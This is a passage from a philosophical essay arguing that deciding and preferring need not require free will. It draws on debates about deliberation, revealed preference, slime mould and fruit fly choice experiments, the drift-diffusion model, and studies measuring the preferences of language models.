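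Searle reaches a similar view from the experience of deciding. He describes a "gap" between our reasons and our decisions, because we don't normally experience our beliefs and desires as enough to make us decide as we do. He finds another gap between deciding and starting to act, and a third between starting a long activity, such as learning a language, and continuing it. A diner who believes in determinism can't wait to see what she will order. Even if she refuses to choose, Searle says, she has to treat refusing as something she is free to do or not do.

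Searle seems right about the diner, but we can describe her experience in two ways. She may experience her decision as undetermined, or she may not experience anything that determines it. Similarly, people don't usually notice what their livers are doing, but they don't experience having no liver. Searle recognises that the experience of the gap might be an illusion.

Kapitan thinks that van Inwagen's argument makes a similar slip. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether anything will cause him to take one path rather than the other. The hiker answers that he is not aware of any such thing, and that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. An action is contingent relative to a set of facts or beliefs if the set implies neither that the person will do it nor that he won't. Van Inwagen needs the hiker to assume that taking the left path is contingent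 relative to all the facts about the past together with the laws of nature. Kapitan takes the words "as far as I can tell" seriously, and thinks the hiker assumes only that it is contingent relative to the hiker's own beliefs.

If deliberating requires only that we don't believe of any particular option that it is determined, a determinist can deliberate without contradicting herself. She believes that the past has determined what she will do, but she doesn't believe of any particular option that it is the one she will take. Similarly, we can believe that one ticket will win a raffle without believing of any particular ticket that it will win. Even if nobody deliberates about an action while believing that it is already determined, it doesn't follow that people who deliberate believe the action is undetermined.

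Kapitan adds that a deliberator must assume her choice would be effective, meaning that she would do the thing if she chose to and wouldn't otherwise. Pereboom gives two conditions for rational deliberation, and Caruso adopts them. First, the deliberator can't be certain which option she will take, and each option must be consistent with everything she is treating as settled, or at least she must not believe that it isn't. Second, she must believe that if she judged an option best after deliberating, she would normally take it as a result.

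### The two doors

Van Inwagen's most famous example shows why not knowing what one will do isn't enough to make deliberation possible. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. It does seem that he can't deliberate about which door to leave by, even though he doesn't know which one he will use and leaving by either is consistent with everything he believes. Van Inwagen argues that a determinist is always in this position, because she thinks the past has closed every option but one and she doesn't know which one is open.

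Pereboom answers that the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by because he can't think that his deliberation would make the right sort of difference. If the left door is locked and he judged it best to leave by that door, he would pull the handle and stay in the room. He knows that this is true of one of the doors, but not which one. So he can't believe of each door that he would leave by it if he judged it best. The philosopher Dana Nelkin points out that he can still deliberate about which handle to try, because he can pull either one.

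Suppose a determinist is wondering whether to take the stairs or the lift. The lift works and the stairs are clear. She can believe that she would take whichever she judged best. That belief can be true even if the past has determined that she will take the stairs, because it has done so through her reasoning, as with the jury's verdict. The locked door would have defeated the man's plan whatever he concluded, but nothing prevents the determinist from acting on her conclusion.

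This seems to explain the difference, but van Inwagen's supporters can change the example. Suppose both doors are unlocked, but the man believes a hypnotist has made it impossible for him to judge one of them best, and he doesn't know which one. He can now believe of each door that he would leave by it if he judged it best. Can he deliberate about which door to use?

Kapitan considers a similar case. Nadia is choosing from 32 flavours in an ice cream shop, and she believes an astrologer who told her the stars have already determined that there is one she won't choose. Kapitan thinks she can still sensibly deliberate, because she is hungry, likes some flavours more than others, and will get a good one only if she thinks about it. That sounds right to me, and the man in the room could reason the same way. But Kapitan admits that people's intuitions clash here and suggests that experimental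 psychology might have to settle the matter.

Other philosophers are unconvinced. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) concludes that Pereboom can't explain why deliberation would be irrational in some cases but appropriate for a determinist. In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette argues that people who think they never have true alternatives can't deliberate fully rationally, because of the connection between deliberating and deciding.

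Even if these critics are right, determinists may still be able to decide. Caruso distinguishes deliberating from deliberating rationally, which requires the relevant beliefs to be consistent. People with inconsistent beliefs make decisions all the time. A man may decide to buy a second car while believing both that he can afford it and that he won't be able to pay the rent. If van Inwagen is right, a determinist who deliberates also has inconsistent beliefs, but she still decides whether to take the lift.

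### Systems with no beliefs about their options

The weaker condition, that deciding requires beliefs about what one could do, is a much bigger problem for the claim that simple systems decide than for free will scepticism. A resonator neuron presumably has no such beliefs, so under this condition it doesn't decide, whether or not some of its activity is undetermined. An objector who relies on the weaker condition is therefore appealing to belief rather than free will.

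The condition's implications for animals are less clear. Pereboom's requirements concern rational deliberation, and a dog might decide which way to run without deliberating rationally. Kapitan suggests that his account applies to all choice, including choice that doesn't come from conscious deliberation. He also says that the relevant assumptions can be states of taking something for granted, which a creature may not be able to put into words. His account therefore seems to allow that a dog can choose. But on that account, a chooser takes its options to be contingent relative to its own beliefs, and it is doubtful whether dogs have any view about their own beliefs. Kapitan could relax this requirement and ask only that the dog's beliefs leave open which option it will take.

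Kapitan also concludes that a being that knows everything couldn't deliberate or choose, because it would already know what it was going to do. This would be true even if it could do anything it liked and nothing in the past determined what it did. This suggests that the condition in his account has more to do with ignorance of the future than with freedom.

An objector might say instead that a decider need only act as if its options were open. The chess program from the previous section arguably does this, since its search affects its move even if it has no belief that it does. If that is enough, the program counts as a decider. If the objector replies that the program doesn't really treat the moves as options because it has no beliefs, then the objector is again requiring a decider to have beliefs.

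The view that decisions are intentional choices can also be applied to machines. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* argues that when an organisation uses an algorithm to solve a decision problem, the organisation, not the algorithm, forms the intention. On this view, when a bank uses software to choose which loans to approve, the bank decides. The software doesn't decide, because it forms no intention, and we can conclude this without determining whether it has free will. It might still be an agent of some kind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action may still show genuine agency.

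### Why blame makes the condition attractive

Many people find the free will condition obvious even though the arguments for it are weak, perhaps partly because of the connection between free will and blame. Mele reports that philosophers commonly assume that a being who never has free will is not morally responsible for anything. On this view, people who have free will can still be responsible for some things they don't do freely. A drunk driver, for example, may be responsible for killing someone even if he didn't lose control of the car of his own free will.

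People also tend to ask who decided something when they want someone to answer for it. Passengers who demand to know who decided to cancel the last train home want someone to hold responsible, not a description of the manager's mental states. A mother who tells her teenage son that skipping the exam was his decision means that he shouldn't blame her for the result. Most of the decisions we discuss are therefore made by people we hold responsible. If responsibility requires free will, these people have free will too, and it is easy to conclude that they couldn't have decided without it.

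This explanation doesn't show that the condition is false, since people can believe something true for a bad reason. But it means an objector can't defend the condition by saying it feels obvious, because it would probably feel obvious even if free will were necessary only for being blamed for a decision.

Young children help us tell these possibilities apart. Suppose a father offers his two-year-old daughter a red cup and a blue one. She reaches for the red cup, stops, looks at the blue one, takes it, and howls when he tries to swap them. She seems to have been unsure which cup she wanted and then made up her mind. But if she then throws the cup on the floor, she won't deserve blame, any more than the three-year-old who took her brother's biscuit. Haggard and colleagues likewise note that few people would hold a one-year-old morally responsible for breaking a plate. Frankfurt counts young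 children as wantons, so the girl with the cup doesn't have free will in his sense either.

An objector can reply that the girl has another kind of free will. Perhaps she took the blue cup for reasons of her own, or perhaps the past didn't determine which cup she would take. Either might be true, but then the objector can no longer use the connection between free will and blame to explain why deciding requires free will. The objector could also make the same reply about a fly, which doesn't deserve blame either.

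The objector may instead deny that she decided. Aristotle would agree, since he held that children don't choose. Someone who follows Mele might also ask whether she formed an intention or just grabbed the cup that caught her eye. Psychologists could test this by checking whether she still goes for the blue cup after her father moves it to the other side of the table or hides it behind his back. They could do this without knowing whether she could deserve blame.

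## Does having a preference require free will?

Steward argues that acts, such as the two-year-old's taking the blue cup, need an open future. Her argument doesn't apply directly to preferences, because a preference is a state rather than an act. The child took the cup at a particular moment, but she may go on preferring it for months, including at meals where her father gives her no choice.

People don't usually choose their preferences. Suppose someone offers a man £1,000 to prefer tripe to chocolate by noon. He can choose to eat tripe and claim to prefer it, but he can't start preferring it just because he wants the money. He might acquire the taste over several months, as many people do with olives, and his choices would then have helped to produce the preference. But few people who prefer chocolate deliberately trained themselves to do so.

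This doesn't refute the free will condition, because a system could have free will without using it to prefer. But it does remove the most natural reason to accept the condition. Deciding seems to require freedom because it seems to be up to us, and preferring chocolate to tripe mostly isn't. Anyone defending the condition needs another reason, and whether there is one depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat it as a pattern in choices, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats it as a comparative evaluation. Neuroscientists say a cell has a preference when it responds more to some inputs than to others.

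### Patterns in choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what shoppers buy without assuming anything about how much satisfaction they get from it. Economists call his approach revealed preference. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears for the same money, her purchase reveals a preference for the apples. This tells us something only if her purchases fit together, so Samuelson proposed a condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. For people who take exactly one item from each menu, it goes like this:

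If someone takes x from a menu that also offers y, she never takes y from a menu that also offers x.

In symbols, let C(S) be the item she takes from menu S. If x and y are different items that are both on menus S and T, and C(S) = x, then C(T) ≠ y. Here are two people choosing among options A, B and C:

| Menu | Ann takes | Bob takes |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| A or C | A | A |
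| A, B or C | A | B |

Ann's choices satisfy the axiom, and we can sum them up as the ranking A first, B second and C third. Bob's choices violate it because he took A when he could have had B, and then took B from the longest menu when he could have had A.

Suppose Cath takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. She hasn't yet violated the axiom, because each pair has appeared on only one menu. But any choice from all three will violate it. If she takes A, she passes over C, which she earlier took over A. Likewise, taking B means passing over A, and taking C means passing over B.

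Free will is not part of the axiom. A program satisfies the axiom as well as Ann does if it gives every option a fixed score, always takes the highest, and breaks ties in a fixed order. A device that picks at random will soon violate it. Ann may still be able to do otherwise given the same past and laws of nature, since she could have that ability and never use it to depart from her ranking. But we can find the pattern in her choices without knowing whether she has it.

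### Does “choice” bring free will back in?

An objector can reply that revealed preference is about choices, and that only free agents choose. On this view, a program's outputs are not choices, even if they form a pattern. Aquinas would presumably say the same of a program as he did of the hound.

The reply fits badly with Samuelson's account. Two shoppers could take the same item from every possible menu even if only one of them had free will. If a preference is just a pattern in what someone takes, as the account holds, the shoppers have the same preferences. Anyone who denies this thinks that preferring involves something besides the pattern, and so rejects the account.

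Samuelson's menus depend on income and prices. Pears are on the shopper's menu if she has enough money for them and would get them if she asked. The objector might say that a menu requires free will because it lists things the chooser could take, and if determinism is true, Ann could take only what she did take, given the same past and laws. But if we removed everything that the past had ruled out, each menu in a deterministic world would contain one item, and nobody could ever violate the axiom. Bob did violate it, so economists can't mean this by a menu.

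Biologists also use "choice" and "decision" in ways that require little of the chooser. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the slime mould *Physarum*, defines decision-making as selecting one of a set of alternatives based on characteristics the entity can perceive. The review recommends this definition because it relies only on observable actions and assumes nothing about the mechanism behind them. That may be slightly optimistic, since whether a slime mould perceives anything is open to dispute. But the perception that the definition assumes does not require free will.

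Choice data do presuppose something about the chooser's mind, as the economist Amartya Sen argued. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he points out that choices aren't statements and so can't contradict each other by themselves. Suppose a polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl and takes an apple when there are two. He has violated the weak axiom, just as Bob did, but his reasoning is sound, because he wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one. We can't tell whether his choices make sense until we know what he is trying to do and how he sees his options. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen had already argued that economists expect consistent choices only because they assume that those choices reflect preferences.

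So the objector is right that we can't interpret choices without assumptions about the chooser. But the assumptions Sen describes are about the guest's aims and how he sees the options. The guest's manners explain his choice even if his upbringing determined that choice.

In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states that help to explain behaviour. Behaviourists, in their sense, think that talk of preferences only redescribes behaviour. Physicists believe in electrons, which they can't see, because their best theories refer to them, and Dietrich and List argue that economists can believe in preferences for the same reason.

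If mentalism is true, choices are evidence of preferences, so preferring might not require free will even if choosing did, just as a patient can have a fever without a thermometer to detect it. Mentalism does make it harder to attribute preferences to simple systems, because a pattern in a system's behavior is not enough. The system must also have an internal state that explains the pattern in the way a preference would.

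### Comparative evaluation

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman holds that preferring one thing to another is judging it better on balance, not merely in one respect. A woman looking for a flat might like the light in one and the low rent of another, and prefer the second after taking everything into account. Hausman calls preferences in everyday speech "overall comparative evaluations". These can leave out some considerations, as when someone says he would prefer to stay at home but has promised to go. Economists need "total comparative evaluations", which include the promise and anything else that affects the choice.

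Hausman argues that preferences are not the same as choices, partly because choices also depend on beliefs. A man who stirs salt into his coffee may prefer sweet coffee but have picked up the wrong jar. His preference explains his choice only if we add that he thought the salt was sugar.

Preference is more likely to require free will on this account than on Samuelson's. Evaluating two flats seems to involve responding to reasons, and many compatibilists think free will is largely a matter of responding to reasons. But control by one's own reasons requires both that the agent's thoughts and wants respond to reasons and that they affect what she does. Preferring seems to need only the first. Frankfurt's unwilling addict prefers, after considering everything, to stay clean, which is why his craving distresses him. He lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, but it would be strange to conclude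 that he has no preference.

He still controls much of what he does, so a defender of the free will condition could say that he has free will in general. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes a harder case, the Weather Watchers. They are rooted to the ground, can't move, and have no disposition to behave in any way, but they have feelings, thoughts and desires, mostly about the weather. A Weather Watcher might enjoy sunshine, dislike drizzle, and hope that the clouds will pass. It seems natural to say that it prefers sun to drizzle, though it has never acted on that preference and never could.

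The objector may answer that the Weather Watchers control their thoughts, for instance by turning their attention from the drizzle to a patch of blue sky. But we can also suppose that their thoughts simply come to them, as ours do when we are half asleep, and I don't see why they would then stop preferring sunshine. A behaviourist will say that the story makes no sense, because nothing could show what the Weather Watchers prefer. That may be right, but this objection makes preference depend on behaviour, which even a fly has, rather than on free will.

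Hausman's account sets a high standard in another way. It is doubtful that a four-month-old who looks longer at one display than another has compared them on balance or judged either one better. If preferring requires this kind of evaluation, the psychologist's sentence about infants and the neuroscientist's sentence about neurons are both doubtful, for reasons unrelated to free will.

### How a resonator neuron prefers a frequency

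The sentence about the neuron comes from Eugene Izhikevich's textbook *Dynamical Systems in Neuroscience* (2007), which distinguishes resonators from integrators. A weak pulse raises an integrator's voltage, which then sinks back to rest. A second pulse adds to whatever remains of the first, so the sooner it comes, the more likely the cell is to fire. After a pulse to a resonator, the voltage sinks past its resting level, rises above it again, and keeps oscillating less and less. Whether a second pulse helps the cell fire then depends on where the voltage is in its oscillation when the pulse arrives.

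A made-up cell with easy numbers shows the effect. Suppose that each pulse raises the voltage by 1 unit and that the cell fires at 1.5 units above rest. After the first pulse, the voltage completes a swing every 20 milliseconds and loses a fifth of its height each time. Its distance from rest after t milliseconds is:

v(t) = 0.8^(t/20) × cos(2πt/20)

If the second pulse arrives after 20 milliseconds, the voltage is back up at 0.8, so the pulse takes it to 1.8 and the cell fires. If the second pulse arrives after 10 milliseconds, the voltage is at its lowest point, about −0.89, so the pulse takes it only to 0.11 and the cell doesn't fire. Pulses that arrive almost together can also make the cell fire, because the voltage has had no time to swing down after the first. But in a steady rhythm, 50 pulses a second can make the cell fire when 100 pulses a second don't.

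"Prefers" is therefore a useful word for what the cell does, because it conveys that the cell responds best to a particular rhythm and that a faster one may produce a weaker response. Figdor's referee thought the word merely redescribed this behaviour. A commenter on *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* develops the complaint, arguing that the preference is just tuning, meaning that the cell's firing rate depends on some physical feature of the stimulus. Neuroscientists who thought the word was misleading people would drop it and show a graph instead.

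The graph wouldn't settle the matter, any more than a graph of infants' looking times would. But it shows how little the neuron needs to meet this standard. If we order rhythms by how strongly the cell responds to them, we get a consistent ranking, but a kitchen scale's readings would give us one too. The cell also doesn't usually take one rhythm and leave another. The experimenter supplies a rhythm, and the cell fires or doesn't. Other comments on the same post mention that one could say a loaded die prefers to land on six, or that atoms prefer eight electrons in their outer shells. In a footnote to her 2014 paper, Figdor recalls that Dennett once ascribed wants to a lectern to explain why it stays where it is.

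If preferring is only responding selectively, the neuron clearly prefers some rhythms, and free will is irrelevant. The equation for the made-up cell is deterministic, and adding chance to it would only blur the preference. Someone who finds this definition too weak can require more, such as a comparison between alternatives or an effect that depends on the system's other states. Requiring free will would be an odd remedy. The die is a poor example of preferring because nothing in it makes use of a six, and that would still be true if the throw were undetermined.

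Another commenter suggests why free will comes to mind anyway. When we watch a bacterium move in response to things we can't see, we readily say that it prefers one place to another, but we would be less inclined to say so if we could see what caused each movement. That seems true of how people think, but learning what causes a preference doesn't usually make it go away. Genes help explain why coriander tastes of soap to some people, and those people still prefer food without it.

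### A slime mould changes its mind

*Physarum polycephalum* lies somewhere between the neuron and the infant. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei but no brain or nervous system, and it creeps about as a yellow mat that can exceed 900 square centimetres. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether its food choices are consistent in the ways economists expect of rational choosers.

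The mould likes oatmeal and avoids light, which damages it. The researchers used both facts in their experiment, which Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes. They kept some moulds fed and others hungry, cut fragments from them, and placed each fragment in a dish with two foods. Each food had a low, medium or high concentration of oatmeal and lay in either light or darkness, which made six options. The researchers then offered fragments three foods at once to see whether adding a poor option changed the preference between the other two.

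The choices between pairs passed the test of transitivity. If the mould preferred one food to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third, so Latty and Beekman could place the foods in a single order. The menus of three produced a different result. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* gives the figures for one comparison:

| Menu | 3% oatmeal, dark | 5% oatmeal, light |
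|---|---|---|
| These two foods | about half | about half |
| These two and 1% oatmeal in the dark | about 80% | about 20% |

Scientific American reports that hungry moulds chose a brightly lit food and a dark 3 per cent food about equally often. When a 1 per cent food was added, they showed little interest in it but chose the dark food about four times as often as the bright one. This would not happen if each fragment of mould had a fixed ranking. A fragment that ranked the bright food above the dark one would not switch because a third food had arrived, so the dark food's share would have stayed at about half or fallen.

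This is the same sort of inconsistency as Bob's, measured in proportions of fragments instead of one person's choices. In a later review, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, Beekman and Latty (2015) note that poor options have similar effects on humans, bees, birds and individual ants. They conclude that these organisms compare the available options instead of giving each one a fixed value. The roundworm *C. elegans* can even behave like Cath. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms significantly preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

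It seems better to treat the weak axiom as a standard that preferences can fail to meet than as a requirement for having them. If it were a requirement, these results would be evidence against preferences in the mould and the worm, but also in human shoppers, who respond to poor options in the same way. Preferences may even fail to meet the standard for good reasons. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal can violate such principles while getting food as fast as possible, because the foods available now may indicate which will be available soon.

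Biologists have a fairly good idea of how the slime mould chooses. Each part of the cell contracts rhythmically, faster near food and slower near light, and the contractions push fluid through a network of veins. Veins that carry more fluid thicken while others shrink, so a small early advantage can grow. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats this kind of feedback as the key to how such systems choose. Free will doesn't appear in any of these explanations, and Latty and Beekman could measure the mould's preferences without knowing whether it had free will.

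The mould's preferences also vary sensibly with its other circumstances, a condition that the resonator neuron seems to fail. Hungry moulds were more likely than fed ones to enter the light if the food there was rich. Beekman and Latty also describe how the mould leaves a trail of slime as it moves and then avoids the slime, which keeps it from searching the same ground twice. But it readily crosses the slime if it detects food on the other side. This still differs greatly from the behaviour of Toby the dog, who leaves the meat alone because of his beliefs. Someone who thinks that preferring requires beliefs can deny that the mould prefers anything, and someone who thinks it requires evaluation can ask whether the mould judges the dark oatmeal better or just flows towards it.

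### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and told them to say which they would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and combined the answers. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best predicted the answers from this formula, in which Φ turns a number into a probability:

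P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If the utilities of x and y differ by one unit and each variance is a half, the model should pick the outcome with the higher utility about 84 per cent of the time. The formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and cycles like Cath's occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have values in a meaningful sense.

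Critics doubt that the answers are stable enough to support this. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested models on questions about cultural values and found that the results varied a great deal with the format. Combining the answers from both orders of a question can also hide instability. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent when it was really responding to the position of the options. Nahmias and colleagues hold that nothing can matter to an agent that can't feel. On that view, even a model that ranked 500 outcomes with perfect consistency could do so without caring about any of them.

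The parties therefore disagree about whether coherence is enough, whether the answers are stable, and whether preferring requires experience. Free will is not among the conditions in dispute. An engineer can easily make a model's answers more or less predetermined, because these programs commonly use random numbers to choose among likely words. With the randomness turned off, the model would give the same answer to the same question much more reliably, but anyone who doubted that it preferred the parrot would have no new reason to believe it did.

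## If one mathematical model fits people and flies, do flies decide?

Researchers who ascribe preferences to language models rely on patterns in the models' answers. Figdor's main evidence that flies decide is also a pattern, in how long flies take to respond and how often they make mistakes. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe the same pattern in people, and in 2014 neuroscientists at Oxford found that the model fits fruit flies too. If this shows that flies decide, anyone who thinks deciding requires free will must either change their mind or accept that flies have free will.

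### How the drift-diffusion model works

In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor credits the model to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff, who developed it from experiments on people making simple choices between two responses. Suppose a student watches dots on a screen. Most move at random, but some move together to the left or right, and she has to press a key to say which. A single glance may mislead her, because at any instant more of the random dots may happen to be moving the wrong way. She does better if she watches for a while and accumulates evidence.

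The model represents her running total of evidence as a point moving along a line:

1. The point starts at 0, halfway between two thresholds. If it reaches +a, she gives the correct response, and if it reaches −a, she gives the wrong one.
2. The evidence pushes the point towards +a at an average rate v, called the drift. Clear evidence gives a high drift.
3. Noise of size s also knocks the point back and forth.
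4. The decision ends when the point first reaches either threshold.

In each short interval Δt, the point moves by

v × Δt + s × √Δt × z

where z is a new random number, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because of the noise, the point sometimes ends up at the wrong threshold even though the evidence favours the right one. Two formulas follow:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

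mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

For positive numbers, tanh rises from 0 towards 1. Here are four cases, with time in arbitrary units:

| Case | v | a | s² | Chance of being correct | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Weaker evidence, higher thresholds | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.05 |
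| Clear evidence, more noise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Halving the drift makes the student slower and less accurate. She can recover her accuracy by moving the thresholds further apart, so that she needs more evidence to decide, but she then takes more than three times as long. Psychologists find the same trade-off between speed and accuracy when they tell people to hurry or to be careful.

In the last case, extra noise makes the student less accurate but faster, because it pushes the point to one threshold or the other sooner. Something similar seems to happen in mice that have to detect a target smell among others. In *Paradoxical relationship between speed and accuracy in olfactory figure-background segregation*, the mice made more mistakes as researchers added background smells, but they also responded sooner. In the fitted model, lower drift and more noise both contributed to the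 mistakes, but only the noise could explain the faster responses.

The measured response time also includes time spent perceiving the picture and pressing the key. The model accounts for these separately as non-decision time.

### Flies in a narrow chamber

In the Oxford experiment, published in *Science* in 2014, Shamik DasGupta, Clara Ferreira and Gero Miesenböck gave flies a similar task with smells. According to the University of Oxford's press release, *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014), the researchers first trained flies to avoid a smell at one concentration. They then put the flies in a narrow chamber with that concentration coming from one end and a different concentration of the same smell from the other.

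*Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions* describes a later version of the task. The chamber was 5 centimetres long and just over a millimetre high. Researchers released the smell at 10 parts per million for 15 seconds and gave the fly an electric shock, and they did this twelve times. In the test, the fly spent two minutes in a chamber with the smell at 10 parts per million in one half and between 1 and 9 in the other. The task is harder when the two concentrations are closer.

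In the 2014 study, the flies moved quickly and almost always went to the correct end when the concentrations were very different, but took longer and made more mistakes when the concentrations were close. DasGupta told the student newspaper Cherwell that decision times ranged from 1.5 seconds for the easier tasks to 3 seconds for the harder ones. The relationship between difficulty, speed and accuracy quantitatively matched the drift-diffusion model.

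A fly that reacted to its first whiff would have made more mistakes on the hard tasks, but it wouldn't have slowed down. The flies did slow down, which is evidence that they gather information before committing to one end.

The researchers also tested flies with mutations in a gene called FoxP. These flies took longer to choose than normal flies, especially when the choice was hard, and were no more accurate or even less accurate. DasGupta compared the evidence to water collecting in a bucket, where the fly decides once the bucket is full. He suggested that in the mutants either the water came in more slowly or the bucket leaked.

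Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, traced the effect to about 160 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a fly's brain. In these cells, signals about the smell gradually raise the voltage until the cell fires. FoxP limits the number of potassium channels, which oppose this rise. Without FoxP, the potassium current nearly doubles, so the cell still fires at the same voltage but needs more input to reach it.

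Figdor mentions that researchers have linked genes in the same family as FoxP to cognitive deficits in humans, but this adds little to the case for flies. Miesenböck warned that it would probably be wrong to call FoxP a "decision-making gene", and its effects on other fly behaviour are unclear. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* reports that flies with one FoxP mutation groomed for longer at a stretch, but the researchers couldn't confirm this with a second mutation. They also found no difference in how FoxP mutants selected actions during courtship.

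### From a shared model to a shared capacity

Figdor distinguishes two reasons for applying a psychological verb to a new creature. The creature may resemble us in ways we can observe, or a mathematical model of our behaviour may also fit its behaviour. She gives the second reason more weight because scientists can't make data fit a model just by wanting them to, and because the fit doesn't depend on whether the creature seems human.

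She models her argument on a traditional one for believing that other people have minds. It goes roughly like this:

1. My decision-making processes cause my choosing behaviour.
2. Scientists have a model of decision-making that fits my choosing behaviour and that of others.
3. Either the terms of the model stand for the same things in others as in me, or I am unique and they stand for something different in others.
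4. The first hypothesis is better, because it explains all the cases.
5. So others probably have decision-making processes too.

The "others" include fruit flies. Figdor describes a successful fit as strong evidence that a creature has the capacity, though other findings could outweigh it.

The third step leaves out some possibilities. Scientists have also fitted the model to monkeys and pigeons, so a critic could say that people, monkeys and pigeons share one process while flies have another that follows the same equations. This explanation would be less simple than Figdor's, but it wouldn't make people unique. Miesenböck's claim was also more cautious than Figdor's. In a report on NWAonline, he said the experiment showed that "similar processes" to those in people occur in flies.

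One of Figdor's own examples raises another difficulty. The Lotka-Volterra model describes how the numbers of predators and their prey rise and fall together. Scientists first used it for sharks and the fish they eat, and others have since extended it to foxes and rabbits, and even to wages and jobs, which aren't predator and prey. Figdor can explain the difference because, on her account, a model consists of equations and a construal, which specifies what the symbols stand for. Economists kept the equations but changed the construal, whereas the Oxford researchers kept the vocabulary of decisions. But then the equations alone don't show that flies decide, and Figdor also needs a reason to think the researchers were right to keep the old construal.

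### The model has no term for free will

The quantities in the model stand for the quality of the evidence, the amount of evidence a decision requires, the noise, and the time spent perceiving and moving. None of them stands for free will, so if the model is a complete account of deciding, deciding doesn't require free will.

However, a model can leave out something necessary. The students in Ratcliff's experiments had to be awake, but the model has no term for being awake. The Lotka-Volterra equations have no term for oxygen, although the sharks would die without it. The lack of a term for free will therefore doesn't refute the free will condition. But people's response times don't support the condition either, since psychologists can account for them without mentioning free will.

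With clear evidence in the example above, noise still makes the student answer wrongly about 12 times in 100, although the drift and the thresholds are the same every time. These errors don't show that she could have done otherwise given the same past and laws of nature, because the noise may stand for small, unmeasured differences between trials. A computer can run the model with "random" numbers from a deterministic formula and produce the same pattern of speed and errors. Even if the noise in a brain is truly due to chance, in this task it mainly causes mistakes, which is hardly what people want from free will.

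The model is more relevant to control by one's own reasons. A student who demands more evidence because a mistake would cost her £10 is responding to a reason, and the model represents her extra caution as a wider gap between the thresholds. Researchers could test whether flies also take longer when mistakes bring a stronger shock. If so, flies would have a little of the flexibility that compatibilists look for, but the model's fit in the 2014 study doesn't show that they have it.

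Miesenböck mentions another kind of freedom in the Oxford press release, "freedom of action from automatic impulses", which he says people regard as a hallmark of intelligence. A fly that holds back until it has smelled enough may well have this freedom. But a fly could hold back even if determinism is true, and nobody would blame it for acting too soon.

Tony Wagstaff, a commenter on Figdor's post, thinks that a free agent's act doesn't simply follow from a process like the one in the model. People can work out what to do and then not do it, so in his view the working out doesn't cause the act. He adds that engineers could in principle build a device that passed the same test as a fruit fly but didn't choose, because it could only do what they had built it to do. Wagstaff is sure that real flies do have a choice, so he isn't defending human uniqueness.

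Figdor replies that the model covers how a decision is made and some of what leads up to it, and doesn't imply that action must follow. She also suspects a regress, because if people haven't really decided until they have decided whether to act on their decision, they will need a third decision about the second, and so on. This seems to misread Wagstaff's objection, which requires people to be *able* to call off what they have decided, but not to make a further decision each time. Figdor's stronger reply is that if deciding requires libertarian free will, whether humans decide is as debatable as whether they have it.

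The imitation fly is still a good reason not to treat a fit with the model as proof that a system decides. But it is also a problem for Wagstaff, who is sure that the fly chooses. If the device and the fly behave in exactly the same way, he can't know this from behaviour alone and needs some other reason to believe it.

### Traffic isn't liquid

Drayson objects that a model can fit a new system that lacks some properties of the original one. Engineers use equations from fluid dynamics to predict the movement of cars, because density and rate of flow are related in traffic as they are in a liquid, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. The equations are inaccurate even for liquids, since they treat liquids as continuous rather than as separate molecules. This simplification helps make such models useful for other systems, and it is also why a good fit reveals so little about what those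 systems are made of.

This objection is serious, but part of Figdor's argument survives it. Traffic isn't liquid, but it does flow, and the equations describe flow. The two cases seem to share the feature that the equations describe. In the drift-diffusion model, that feature is the accumulation of noisy evidence up to a threshold, so the crucial question is whether deciding is just this accumulation or whether the accumulation is only something that happens when people decide.

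There is some reason to think that reaching a threshold is only part of deciding. If the evidence favours neither side, the drift is 0, but noise still eventually carries the point to a threshold. With the distance to each threshold (a) and the noise level (s) both equal to 1, this takes 1 unit of time on average, and the answer is right half the time. In the model, this counts as a decision like any other, although many people would call it a guess.

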